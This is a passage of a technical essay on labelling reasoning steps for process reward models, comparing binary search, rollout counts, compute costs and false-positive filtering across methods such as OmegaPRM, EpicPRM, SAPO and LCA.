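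How often this happens depends on the success probabilities. Suppose the completer succeeds 60% of the time from valid prefixes and recovers 5% of the time from any prefix that contains the error at step 3. A wrong prefix then passes an eight-rollout test 34% of the time. A sequential search needs only one wrong prefix to fail the test, the one ending at step 3, so it finds the exact step 66% of the time. Halving needs the prefixes ending at steps 8, 4 and 3 all to fail, so it finds the exact step 29% of the time. The sequential search lands within two steps of the error 96% of the time, compared with 54% for halving.

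Halving does better than sequential search when the completer is weak. Suppose the error is at step 13, the completer makes no repairs, and each completion from a valid prefix has a 30% chance of success. A valid prefix then fails its test about 6% of the time. Sequential search has to test 12 valid prefixes and finds the right step 49% of the time. Halving tests two, at steps 8 and 12, and finds it 89% of the time.

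So binary search is less affected by false negatives than testing the steps in order, but more affected by false positives. On hard questions with a weak completer, it can use less compute and be more accurate. With a completer that often repairs mistakes, it still uses less compute but misplaces the first error more often. Some of the predictions that Ding and colleagues found to be slightly late could, under binary search, miss the first wrong step by half the solution.

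### Searches that recover from a bad verdict

Much of the error comes from letting a single successful completion decide which half to search next. Sun and colleagues instead pass a prefix only if its success rate is more than half the completer's solve rate on the bare question. That solve rate is available from the start, whereas the relative rule in *GenPRM* compares each step with the one before it, which binary search usually hasn't tested.

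If the solve rate is 60% in the example with the error at step 3, a prefix needs a success rate above 30%, or at least three successes in eight rollouts. A wrong prefix with a 5% chance of repair gets that many less than 1% of the time. A valid prefix with a 60% chance of success gets fewer than three about 5% of the time. With this rule, binary search finds the exact step about 93% of the time instead of 29%. The rule would help little if the completer repaired the error in 40% of its rollouts.

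Sun and colleagues chose the cut-off of one half after comparing the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that the graders had rejected still led to at least one success. They didn't test how other cut-offs would affect data quality, because of the cost. They also weight each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, which is higher when the completer assigned a lower probability to its own text. This is meant to estimate the chance of success better than a plain count, but the published formula gives more weight to the *less* likely rollouts, which seems backwards.

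A simple precaution before accepting the result is to retest the last prefix that passed. If step 8 passed only because one rollout happened to repair the error, eight new rollouts will all fail 66% of the time, and the search can then return to the first half. A valid prefix with a 60% chance of success per rollout would fail the retest less than 0.1% of the time. The retest adds eight rollouts to the original 32.

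The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related method, Pivotal Token Search, which looks for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success, to build preference data for training. It splits a solution into segments and keeps splitting any segment across which the success probability changes by more than a set amount, rather than discarding half the solution after each test. If the probability is 0.6 at the question, 1/8 after step 8 and 0 at the end, it falls by 0.475 in the first half and 0.125 in the second. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would split only the first half, despite the lucky repair.

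According to the report, this search finds every pivotal token only if the success probability is nearly monotone, meaning it moves mostly in one direction. If a segment contains both a mistake and its correction, the probability falls and then recovers, so the net change may be too small to trigger a split.

The size of a drop is also hard to measure with few rollouts. With eight rollouts per prefix, the measured success rates of two prefixes will typically differ by about 0.25 even when both true rates are 0.5. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which also studies sudden drops, warns that absolute changes in estimated success are statistically unreliable for this reason. It runs rollouts from every token, which avoids any assumption about how the success rate changes along the solution, but the compute required grows with the square of the solution's length.

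Binary search with unreliable tests also has a mathematical theory. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) consider $n$ biased coins ordered by their chance of landing heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target value, to within a margin $\varepsilon$. The number of tosses needed grows in proportion to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes four times as many tosses. The paper's algorithm finds the crossing with any chosen level of reliability.

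Prefixes resemble such coins, with rollouts as tosses, but their success probabilities needn't be in order. In Luo and colleagues' own example, they rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then fall to 0. A better search algorithm also can't help if any prefix with a success probability above zero counts as correct and the completer can repair the error, because the wrong prefix then has a true success probability above zero.

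### Keeping the rollouts in a tree

One search through a 16-step solution produces 32 completions. Many of them end in wrong answers, and each continues from a prefix with a known success rate. Luo and colleagues store the completions and run later searches on them.

The storage is a tree with the question at its root. Each node, or *state*, holds a prefix $s$, its rollouts, its success rate $\text{MC}(s)$, and the number of times $N(s)$ that a search has started from it. An edge is the step or steps between one state and the next. The example search adds states after steps 4, 6 and 7.

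Later searches start only from states with success rates strictly between 0 and 1. A rate of 0 suggests that the prefix already contains the error, and a rate of 1 means that no rollout from it went wrong. With eight rollouts per state, the example has six wrong completions from step 4 and four from step 6. A search through one of these completions only has to cover the part after the shared prefix.

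To decide which rollout $r$ to search next, Luo and colleagues give each one a score:

$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1 - \text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

Here $\text{len}(r)$ is the length of the rollout in tokens, and the settings are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. The score rises with the success rate of the prefix and falls with the length of the rollout:

| Success rate of the prefix | Rollout length | Score |
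|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 250 tokens | 0.87 |
| 4/8 | 250 tokens | 0.67 |
| 1/8 | 250 tokens | 0.52 |
| 7/8 | 1,000 tokens | 0.74 |

Short rollouts from prefixes where the completer usually succeeds therefore score highest among the wrong answers. Luo and colleagues expect the errors in these rollouts to be the most useful for training, because the completer should have been able to avoid them. They took the idea from Lightman and colleagues, who preferred to show their human graders convincing solutions with wrong answers. A promising prefix also makes false negatives less likely, though it doesn't stop the completer from repairing an earlier mistake.

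A second term favours states from which few searches have started:

$$U(s) = c \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(s_i)}}{1 + N(s)}, \qquad c = 0.125$$

The search picks the rollout with the highest $Q + U$. According to Luo and colleagues, this favours rarely visited states at first and high-scoring rollouts later. But with their constant, the bonus for an unvisited state grows from 0.125 after one visit elsewhere in the tree to 1.25 after 100. It is then 0.625 higher than the bonus for a state visited once, which outweighs any difference in success rate because the first factor of $Q$ only ranges from 0.5 to 1. Each search usually adds new states, so late searches probably still go mostly to unvisited states, and the search chooses among them by $Q$.

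*From Static to Dynamic* uses nearly the same $Q$ but weights the two terms by $1 - w$ and $w$, where $w = e^{-t/T}$ shrinks with the number of iterations $t$ at a rate set by $T$. Exploration therefore does fade as the tree grows.

After each search, OmegaPRM updates the counts and success rates. It stops when it has made 100 searches for a question or has no candidates left.

OmegaPRM splits solutions into steps by length rather than at line or paragraph breaks. Luo and colleagues stop the search when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution, so a cut can fall in the middle of an equation. They had noticed that many of the line-based steps in *Math-Shepherd* weren't coherent either, and suspected that training doesn't need meaningful cuts. Their pieces were about as long as ordinary steps. Because the cutoff is a fixed number of tokens, a solution twice as long as the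 average has about 32 pieces and needs five tests.

### The claimed 75-fold gain

Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million labels from the MATH training questions, after removing questions that their completer always or never solved. They report that, for the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points and testing every step produced 200,000, but they don't define a data point. These figures would make OmegaPRM 75 times as efficient, although binary search alone only reduces the number of steps tested from 16 to 4 in a 16-step solution.

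Reusing rollouts explains only a small part of the difference. It avoids writing a new solution for each search, which is one completion in 33. It also shortens the searches, since a stored rollout that starts after piece 8 needs three tests instead of four, and one that starts after piece 12 needs two. This raises the saving to between five- and eightfold, compared with the 128 rollouts needed to test a whole solution.

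The rest probably comes from the counting. A search through 16 pieces can yield very different numbers of labels, depending on which steps count:

| What counts as a data point | Average per search (32 rollouts) |
|---|---|
| A solution with its first error located | 1 |
| A single piece with a tested or known state on both sides | 1.5 |
| Every piece up to and including the first error | 8.5 |
| Every piece in the solution | 16 |

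These averages assume the error is equally likely to be in any piece. Luo and colleagues write that each edge with a single step can serve as a training example, which corresponds to the second row. In the search that ended at step 7, the edges cover four steps, two steps and one step, so only the last would qualify. By that count, halving takes 21 rollouts per label, while testing every step takes only eight.

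The reported totals can't both be counts of separately tested steps. At eight rollouts each, 200,000 step labels would take 1.6 million rollouts. That is enough for 50,000 searches, and to reach the other total, each search would have to produce 300 labels from a solution of about 16 pieces.

The totals make more sense if the 200,000 are whole solutions and the 15 million are steps. There were 12,000 questions before filtering, so 100 searches for each would take at most 1.2 million searches and about 38 million rollouts. The same number of rollouts could test every step of 300,000 solutions, fairly close to 200,000. Getting 15 million data points from 1.2 million searches means 12.5 per search, which is possible if steps that weren't tested directly are also counted. A fourfold saving multiplied by 16 steps per solution gives 64, not far from the ratio of 75 between the two totals. This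 reconstruction from the published settings doesn't prove that the units differ, but mixed units are common in this literature. For example, a comparison by Ding and colleagues lists PRM800K, which has roughly 800,000 step labels, as 264,000 training samples.

The open reimplementation of OmegaPRM in *MM-PRM* provides a further check. It allowed up to 200 searches or 1,000 rollouts for each of 10,000 questions and produced about 747,000 step labels, or 75 per question. If every question used its full budget, each label took about 13 rollouts. The average would be lower if some questions ran out of candidates early. But to match the ratio of 15 million labels from 1.6 million rollouts, it would have had to use just eight rollouts per question, which is enough to test only one prefix. The project page by ModalMinds, the group that released the code, reports over a million labels from the same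 number of questions, which doesn't change this conclusion.

When planning a labelling run, it is safer to assume that binary search reduces the work per located error by a factor of two to four than by a factor of 75. The factor is two if the alternative is a sequential search that stops at the first failure, and Sun and colleagues measured even less on ten-step solutions. There is no saving if every step needs a soft label, because binary search measures the success rate at only about four of the 16 positions.

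## What the completions cost and how to need fewer

The number of tokens a labelling run generates is a product of four quantities:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{solutions} \times \text{labelled steps} \times \text{rollouts per step} \times \text{average tokens left to the end}$$

The first three alone give the number of rollouts. The last step of a solution needs none, because the answer check labels it. Suppose each of $S$ solutions has $T$ steps of $\ell$ tokens, and a completion is about as long as the part of the solution it replaces. With $k$ rollouts per step, the total is then

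$$S \cdot k \cdot \ell \cdot \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Labelling 100,000 ten-step solutions with eight rollouts from each of the first nine steps takes 7.2 million rollouts. At 50 tokens per step, the rollouts average 250 tokens, so the run generates 1.8 billion tokens. Writing the solutions themselves takes only 50 million.

Longer solutions raise the cost quickly, because they have more steps to label and each completion also has further to go:

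| Each of the 100,000 solutions has | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 50 tokens | 7.2 million | 1.8 billion |
| 20 steps of 50 tokens | 15.2 million | 7.6 billion |
| 100 steps of 50 tokens | 79.2 million | 198 billion |
| 10 steps of 500 tokens | 7.2 million | 18 billion |

The last two rows both describe 5,000-token solutions, a length that is not unusual for a reasoning model. Treating ten lines as one step reduces the compute elevenfold, but the labels then locate an error only to within ten lines.

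The machine time needed for a given number of tokens depends on how fast the completer runs on the available hardware. If one GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second across many parallel rollouts, the ten-step job takes 250 GPU-hours and the hundred-step job takes 27,500. A completer with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much computation per token.

Real jobs are often larger than this example. *Math-Shepherd* labelled around 440,000 solutions. According to *From Static to Dynamic*, these solutions average six to seven steps, and steps in such datasets average 32 to 46 tokens. At eight rollouts per step, labelling them would take roughly 19 million rollouts and 2.5 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team started from about 500,000 questions with six to eight solutions each. If those solutions resembled the ten-step example, labelling all of them would take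 216 to 288 million rollouts.

Published rollout counts sometimes leave out a factor. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example with 10,000 problems, ten solutions per problem and eight steps per solution, for a total of 800,000 rollouts. That is only one rollout per step. With the usual eight rollouts per step, the total is 6.4 million.

### Savings that barely change hard labels

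A hard label is "correct" as soon as one rollout succeeds, so the remaining rollouts can't change it. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$ and the limit is $k$, stopping at the first success takes on average

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

rollouts. With a limit of eight, this is 1.7 for $p = 0.6$ and 5.7 for $p = 0.1$. A step from which the completer never succeeds still takes all eight. In a mixture where 70% of the steps have $p = 0.6$ and 30% have $p = 0.1$, the average is 2.9, a saving of 64%.

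Stopping at the first success leaves the hard labels just as reliable but loses the success rates. The developer can't train on soft labels later, raise the cut-off to two successes, or pick out the solutions whose positive labels are backed by many successes. Recording which attempt succeeded keeps a little of this information. Rollouts from one prefix also have to run one after another, though a machine can work on thousands of other prefixes in the meantime.

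Another way to need fewer completions is to run rollouts only on solutions with wrong final answers and mark every step of the others as correct. If the completer solves 60% of the questions, this removes 60% of the solutions. When the completer also wrote the solution, the solution's own ending counts as a successful completion from every step, so the usual rule, under which one success is enough, would give every step a hard label of 1 anyway. Fresh rollouts would still catch some wrong steps that the completer seldom repairs but happened to repair in this solution. This matters mainly on olympiad problems, where solutions with right answers often contain a wrong step.

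The completer also has to read each prefix before continuing it. In the ten-step example, with questions of 100 tokens, rereading the prefix for every rollout means processing about 2.5 billion tokens, more than the run generates. But a language model can store its internal results for text it has already read. Eight rollouts can then share one reading of their prefix, and after reading the prefix for step four, the completer only has to read one more step to have the prefix for step five. With full reuse, it reads about 55 million tokens. The labels don't change, and the only drawback is the memory needed for the stored results.

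These savings combine well with binary search, which tests an average of 3.4 prefixes in a ten-step solution. Suppose half of the 100,000 solutions have wrong answers, and the completer succeeds from valid prefixes 60% of the time and never repairs an error. Searching only the solutions with wrong answers and stopping each test at the first success takes about 760,000 rollouts instead of 7.2 million. Nearly 80% of those 760,000 rollouts go to prefixes that fail their test, because each failure takes all eight attempts.

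### A learned scorer that proposes where to look

SAPO (self-adaptive process optimization) reduces the number of tests further by training a reward model during the labelling and using it to guess where the first error is. The reward model scores every step, and the step with the largest drop in score becomes the proposed first error. The completer then runs rollouts from only two prefixes, one ending just before the proposed step and one ending with it.

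If the earlier prefix passes and the later one fails, the program keeps the proposed label. If both pass, the error must come later, so the program relabels the proposed step as correct. If both fail, the error came earlier, so the program marks one more step as wrong. The correction moves the boundary by only one step, so a proposal that is three steps off is still two steps off afterward. The rollouts also become extra training examples.

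Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured computation and time on one GPU, using a completer with 0.5 billion parameters. Their method needed a third to a half as much of both as testing every step, and also less than binary search. However, the method needs labels to train its first reward model, and they used binary search to produce them.

The proposals were often wrong, disagreeing with the rollouts 51% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the training round. Even so, on a grade-school test set that GPT-4o had labelled, the resulting reward model matched the completer's rollout verdicts more closely than versions trained in the style of *Math-Shepherd* or OmegaPRM. The team also used the reward models to train the completers. Replacing the proposals with random steps lowered the completers' accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% to 40.9% for the smallest model and from 34.2% to 31.7%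 for one with a billion parameters. All the models had at most two billion parameters, and grade-school solutions are short. The saving should grow with longer solutions, since the number of tests stays at two, but a bad proposal will also be able to miss by more.

### More rollouts for uncertain steps

AMCS, the adaptive method in *From Static to Dynamic*, varies the number of rollouts instead. It starts with six per step and adds more, up to 32, while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. Steps with success rates below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7 rollouts, and steps between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20. The paper usually compares AMCS with a fixed 16 rollouts.

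This allocation is sensible for soft labels. The standard error is about 0.11 both for a step with a true rate of 0.5 and 20 rollouts and for a step with a true rate of 0.1 and 7 rollouts. The saving depends on the share of steps that are uncertain. If every step needed either 7 or 20 rollouts, the average would stay below 16 as long as fewer than 69% of the steps needed 20.

For hard labels, this allocation is nearly the reverse of what is needed. The difficult part is telling a success rate of zero from one slightly above it, and AMCS gives such steps few rollouts. If a valid step has a success rate of 0.05, all seven rollouts fail 70% of the time. Stopping at the first success instead uses most of the rollouts on steps that keep failing.

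AMCS also sorts the rollouts into three clusters by their length and the model's confidence, and estimates a success rate for each cluster. The final estimate averages these rates, weighting each cluster by its number of rollouts. This equals total successes divided by total rollouts, which is the ordinary soft label. The clusters can still affect when the sampling stops.

A reward model trained on 200,000 AMCS-labelled solutions averaged 31.7% best-of-$N$ accuracy over four benchmarks when choosing among solutions by GLM-4-9B, compared with 30.9% for a model trained on PRM800K and 30.2% for the *Math-Shepherd* model. These datasets contain different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling. The paper also lists MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, as a source of its training problems, which may have inflated the 31.7% average.

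EpicPRM, the framework by Sun, Du and colleagues, chooses the number of rollouts per prefix separately for each question, not for each step. It starts with 16 rollouts from the bare question and adds more until at least ten succeed, up to a maximum of 72. It then uses that number for every prefix of the question's solutions. In the team's comparison of search methods on 800 wrong solutions, combining this with their adjusted binary search took 70,400 rollouts and 27.3 million tokens. Plain binary search with a fixed 48 rollouts per prefix used nearly twice as many rollouts and about one and a half times as many tokens.

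EpicPRM's reported saving of 64% of the tokens is relative to a sequential search with 48 rollouts per prefix, six times the usual number. A sequential search with eight rollouts per prefix would test the same 4,204 prefixes with about 34,000 rollouts, less than half of what EpicPRM used, but its labels would be noisier. EpicPRM therefore saves computation mainly when the labels need to be precise.

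Precise labels can make up for the extra completions they take if the reward model then needs fewer labels. Sun, Du and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on three datasets. It reached a *ProcessBench* F1 of 35.5 with their 50,000 labelled steps, 26.6 with the much larger *Math-Shepherd* dataset and 41.1 with PRM800K. In best-of-128 tests on MATH problems, using solutions from three different models, training on their data gave better results than *Math-Shepherd* all three times and PRM800K twice. They had also chosen dissimilar solutions for each question and balanced correct and incorrect steps, so label precision doesn't account for all of the gain.

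*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* gives a theoretical reason why a small, well-chosen dataset can compete with a larger one. In its simplified model of training, a step that an ideal reward model would score $q$ produces an average squared gradient proportional to $q(1-q)$. This average is about five times as large for a step with a score of 0.5 as for one with a score of 0.95.

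Building the EpicPRM dataset took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours, or 75 GPU-seconds per labelled step. This work used two completers and many rollouts per prefix, so its GPU time isn't a reliable estimate for a run with eight rollouts per prefix.

### Getting more out of the same rollouts

The rollouts from neighbouring steps contain overlapping information. If the completer writes the next step itself, the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes it could lead to. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use this to combine two success rates that the labelling run has already measured:

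$$\hat V_t^{\text{new}} = c\,\hat V_t + (1-c)\,\hat V_{t+1}$$

The combined estimate is still unbiased. Its variance is

$$c^2\,\frac{V_t(1-V_t)}{k} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(1-V_{t+1})]}{k} + \mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1})\right)$$

where the last term reflects how much the value depends on which next step the completer happens to write. Suppose $V_t$ is 0.5, the next values have a standard deviation of 0.3, and $k$ is eight. The best $c$ is then 0.78, and the estimate is about as precise as one from ten rollouts. The simulation in the paper gives the same result, a gain equivalent to 25% more rollouts at no extra inference cost.

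In practice the values and their spread are unknown, so the method estimates them from the success rates and the reward model's predictions. It then tries several values of $c$ and keeps the original success rate if none appears to reduce the variance. The team tested the method on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. In best-of-128 tests on MATH problems, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.6% with a reward model built on DeepSeekMath, but only from 31.6% to 31.8% with one built on Qwen2.5-Math. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by about one percentage point with both models.

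The estimate is unbiased only when averaged over the next steps the completer might write, but a labelled solution contains just one of them. If six of eight rollouts succeed after a sound step and none succeed after the mistake that follows it, using $c = 0.78$ lowers the sound step's label from 0.75 to 0.59, which makes the error harder to locate. The method also conflicts with labelling only wrong-answer solutions, because the next steps in those are worse than average and lower every estimate. The method suits a model that predicts the chance of success better than one that has to find errors.

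The compute can also go to sampling more solutions instead of more rollouts. For *Full-Step-DPO*, a method for training a model on preferences between solutions, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions per question and labelled every step 1 if the solution's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This amounts to using the rest of the solution as each step's only rollout. In the ten-step example, 32 solutions take 16,000 tokens, while eight rollouts from every step of a single solution take 18,000.

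The labels are crude because every valid step before a mistake gets a 0. The reward model has to learn from other solutions that similar steps often lead to right answers. Xu and colleagues report that the reward model performed reasonably well, and suggest that the greater variety of solutions made up for the less accurate labels.

### Step scores without any rollouts

Several newer methods also start from final answers alone but try to identify the step responsible. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their reward model predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error. Training combines these predictions into one for the whole solution and compares it with the answer check.

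Taking the highest $p_t$ would follow the assumption most directly, but it fails. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can learn to judge that one and give meaningless scores to the rest. The method, called LCA (learnable credit assignment), uses a weighted average instead:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Every prefix gets some weight, and more suspicious ones get more. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$, while the plain average is 0.5. The model can locate errors this way because valid openings also appear in solutions with right answers, where training penalises it for flagging them.

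Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough $\alpha$, the correct labels are the unique best solution to this training problem. The proof requires that valid prefixes don't occur overwhelmingly in solutions with wrong answers, and this condition fails on questions that the solution-writing model almost never solves. The method therefore has the same weakness on hard questions as rollouts from a weak completer, and both depend on reference answers.

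*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), takes a different route. It trains an outcome reward model whose score for a solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into a part for each step. These *implicit process rewards* need only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions.

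The LCA paper compares these methods with rollout-based ones on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, using the same base models. Best-of-$N$ accuracy is the average over three solution-writing models and three values of $N$ on MATH problems, where majority voting gets 50.2%.

| Training method | Needs rollouts | *ProcessBench* F1, Qwen 7B | *ProcessBench* F1, Llama 3B | Best-of-$N$, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
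| *Math-Shepherd* hard labels | Yes | 27.8 | 21.8 | 53.8% |
| OmegaPRM | Yes | 30.8 | 25.3 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | Yes | 29.1 | 25.9 | 54.2% |
| PQM, which learns to rank steps by value | Yes | 38.1 | 30.2 | 52.0% |
| Implicit process rewards | No | 32.5 | 30.9 | 49.6% |
| LCA | No | 40.2 | 37.6 | 55.2% |

On this data, the extra computation for rollouts gave no overall advantage over LCA, which relied on the answer checks. PQM did better than LCA on both olympiad-level sets with the Qwen model, however. LCA also had a small advantage over the other methods because $\alpha$ was chosen using the MATH part of *ProcessBench*.

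The result is weaker evidence about rollouts on better data. SCAN scores 29.1 in this comparison, but 59.1 on the data that Ding and colleagues generated for it, slightly above the same Qwen model's score with PRM800K's human labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse than human labels. It nearly matched full step supervision in a separate test on PRM800K solutions, but for that test they derived the whole-solution labels from the human step labels, which are cleaner than answer checks.

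A model can also measure a step's effect on the answer without writing the rest of the solution. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and to incorrect alternatives. This cut labelling time and computation by more than 80% compared with rollouts. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, also score steps by the information they add. Their method needs problems paired with solutions and a function that validates answers, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Reading answer probabilities directly probably works less well for early steps in long problems, because even a good step may barely change the probabilities when most of the work remains.

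The reward model can also produce the step labels itself. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution, give a verdict on each step and then judge the solution as a whole. Training rewards only the overall judgement, but the developer then uses the step verdicts as labels.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes even the need for reference answers. A language model reads solutions with a plus or minus sign inserted after each step, and the probabilities it assigns to those signs are used to score how plausible a proposed first error is. It scores several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. A reward model then learns to propose error positions that score highly. The joint score needs a correction because it can be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch has the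 same proposed error position.

An unsupervised reward model, built using a general model of 14 billion parameters and the PRM800K solutions without their labels, averages an F1 of 48.4 on *ProcessBench*. Asking the same language model to score each solution separately gives 37.2. Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on the human labels. In best-of-8 tests on three benchmarks, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1%, the *Math-Shepherd* model 60.4% and the version trained on human labels 60.0%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, so a developer who only wants to choose among eight solutions may not need rollouts. The unsupervised method requires a language model that can already judge the steps fairly well, and its training never checks those judgements against a known answer.

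## Wrong steps that get good labels

A hard label marks a wrong step as correct whenever at least one completion still reaches the right answer. Such a *false positive* can happen in five ways.

### Five routes to the right answer

The quartic problem from *Math-Shepherd*, with $p(x)=(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-r)$ and $p(0)+p(4)=6r+(24-6r)=24$, can illustrate all five. In the first four rows of the table, the solution's latest step gives $p(0)$ as $-6r$ instead of $6r$. In the last row, the latest step gives the coefficient of $x^3$ as $6+r$ instead of $-(6+r)$.

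| Route | What the completer does next |
|---|---|
| Open correction | Gets $24-12r$, notices that the answer shouldn't depend on $r$, recalculates $p(0)$ and reaches 24 |
| Silent correction | Writes $6r+24-6r=24$ without mentioning that the sign has changed |
| Cancelling errors | Makes a second sign slip, $p(4)=24+6r$, and adds $-6r$ to get 24 |
| Guess or recall | Gets $24-12r$ and answers 24, either because it expects a plain number or because it has seen the problem before |
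| Irrelevant error | Calculates $p(0)$ and $p(4)$ from the factors and never uses the coefficient |

Errors that cancel can distort the labels twice. If the written solution contains both sign slips, a completer that starts after the second one only has to add $-6r$ and $24+6r$, so it will nearly always reach 24. The second mistake therefore raises the success rate and looks like progress.

Competition answers are often small whole numbers, which makes them easier to guess. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that the 20 most common answers covered 53% of the olympiad problems they had collected. A completer that guessed uniformly at random among those 20 would be right at least once in eight tries on about 18% of the problems.

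The unsupported claim that $r=4$ is also an irrelevant error.

### How often flawed solutions end well

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team sampled eight solutions per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and manually checked a random selection of those with right answers. They found a wrong step in 5.1% of the selected solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

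These figures bear directly on the shortcut of marking every step correct when a solution's answer is right. On Omni-MATH, the shortcut would put at least one false positive in 43.4% of those solutions. For rollouts, the more useful figure is the reverse one, the share of *flawed* solutions that still end in the right answer. Let $S$ be the solve rate and $e$ the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step. If every wrong answer comes from a flawed solution, the share is

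$$\frac{S\,e}{S\,e + (1-S)}$$

The solve rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a model of this kind:

| Dataset | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Assumed solve rate | Flawed solutions that end in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1% | 95% | 49% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 80% | 32% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 40% | 15% |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4% | 30% | 16% |

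Flawed solutions are much more common on hard problems, but each one is less likely to reach the right answer. This fits the finding in *SCAN* that a strong completer places errors too late mainly on questions it usually solves. Recovery rates also vary widely around the averages, as some mistakes always prevent a right answer and others never do. If each rollout had a 32% chance of recovering from a wrong step, a hard label based on eight rollouts would mark that step as good 95% of the time, because one correct rollout is enough.

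Xie and colleagues checked seven completers against their test subset of PRM800K, and the hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. The disagreements include both false positives and false negatives.

### Discounting rollouts that revise the step

To reduce the false positives, Xie and colleagues add a judge, a language model that reads the successful rollouts before the program counts them:

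1. Run eight rollouts from the prefix that ends with the step, as usual.
2. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, show the judge the problem, the earlier steps, the step itself and the rollout.
3. If the rollout succeeded by explicitly revising or negating the step, count it as a failure for that step.
4. Give the step a hard label based on the successes that remain.

Suppose three of the eight rollouts from $p(0)=-6r$ reach 24, and all three openly rework the sign. The label changes from 1 to 0 only if the judge catches all three, because a single remaining success keeps it at 1. A judge that catches 80% of such rollouts, independently of one another, would catch all three only 51% of the time. Running more rollouts makes this worse, because the judge has more successes to catch.

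The judge improved label quality for every completer. The table shows the results with a 7-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. F1 here is the usual classification F1.

| Completer | Agreement with humans, before | After | F1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 67.2% | 67.4 | 72.6 |
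| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 52.1 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% | 55.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 54.9 | 68.0 |

F1 rose by between 3.3 and 16.4 points, and it rose most for the three general-purpose completers. A 14B judge had equal or slightly higher agreement with humans, but its F1 was lower for three of the seven completers.

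Under the stated method, the judge can only change labels from correct to wrong. The agreement and F1 figures are consistent with that only if F1 treats wrong steps as the class to detect. If it does, the figures imply that, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, the judge caught about 13 more wrong steps per 100 steps in the subset but also rejected about 6 valid ones. The same calculation puts the share of wrong steps in the subset between 45% and 59%. Giving every step the more common label would therefore reach at least 50% agreement, so 61% to 67% is not very impressive.

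The loss of valid steps seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the judge as a "high-precision filter". One likely cause is that the prompt is broader than the method. Under the prompt, the judge must decide whether the step is actually correct, even if the reasoning after it reaches the right answer, and look for later corrections as evidence. The judge is therefore partly grading the step itself, and can make the same mistakes as any other model that grades steps.

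### Letting the reward model revise its labels

The second stage of the method is meant for the remaining errors, especially false negatives, which the judge can't undo. Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the judged labels and have it score every training step. Where its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score becomes the new label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

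They then retrain the model and repeat the process, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A step labelled 0 that the model scores at 0.9 is relabelled 0.9, and a step labelled 1 that it scores at 0.35 is relabelled 0.35.

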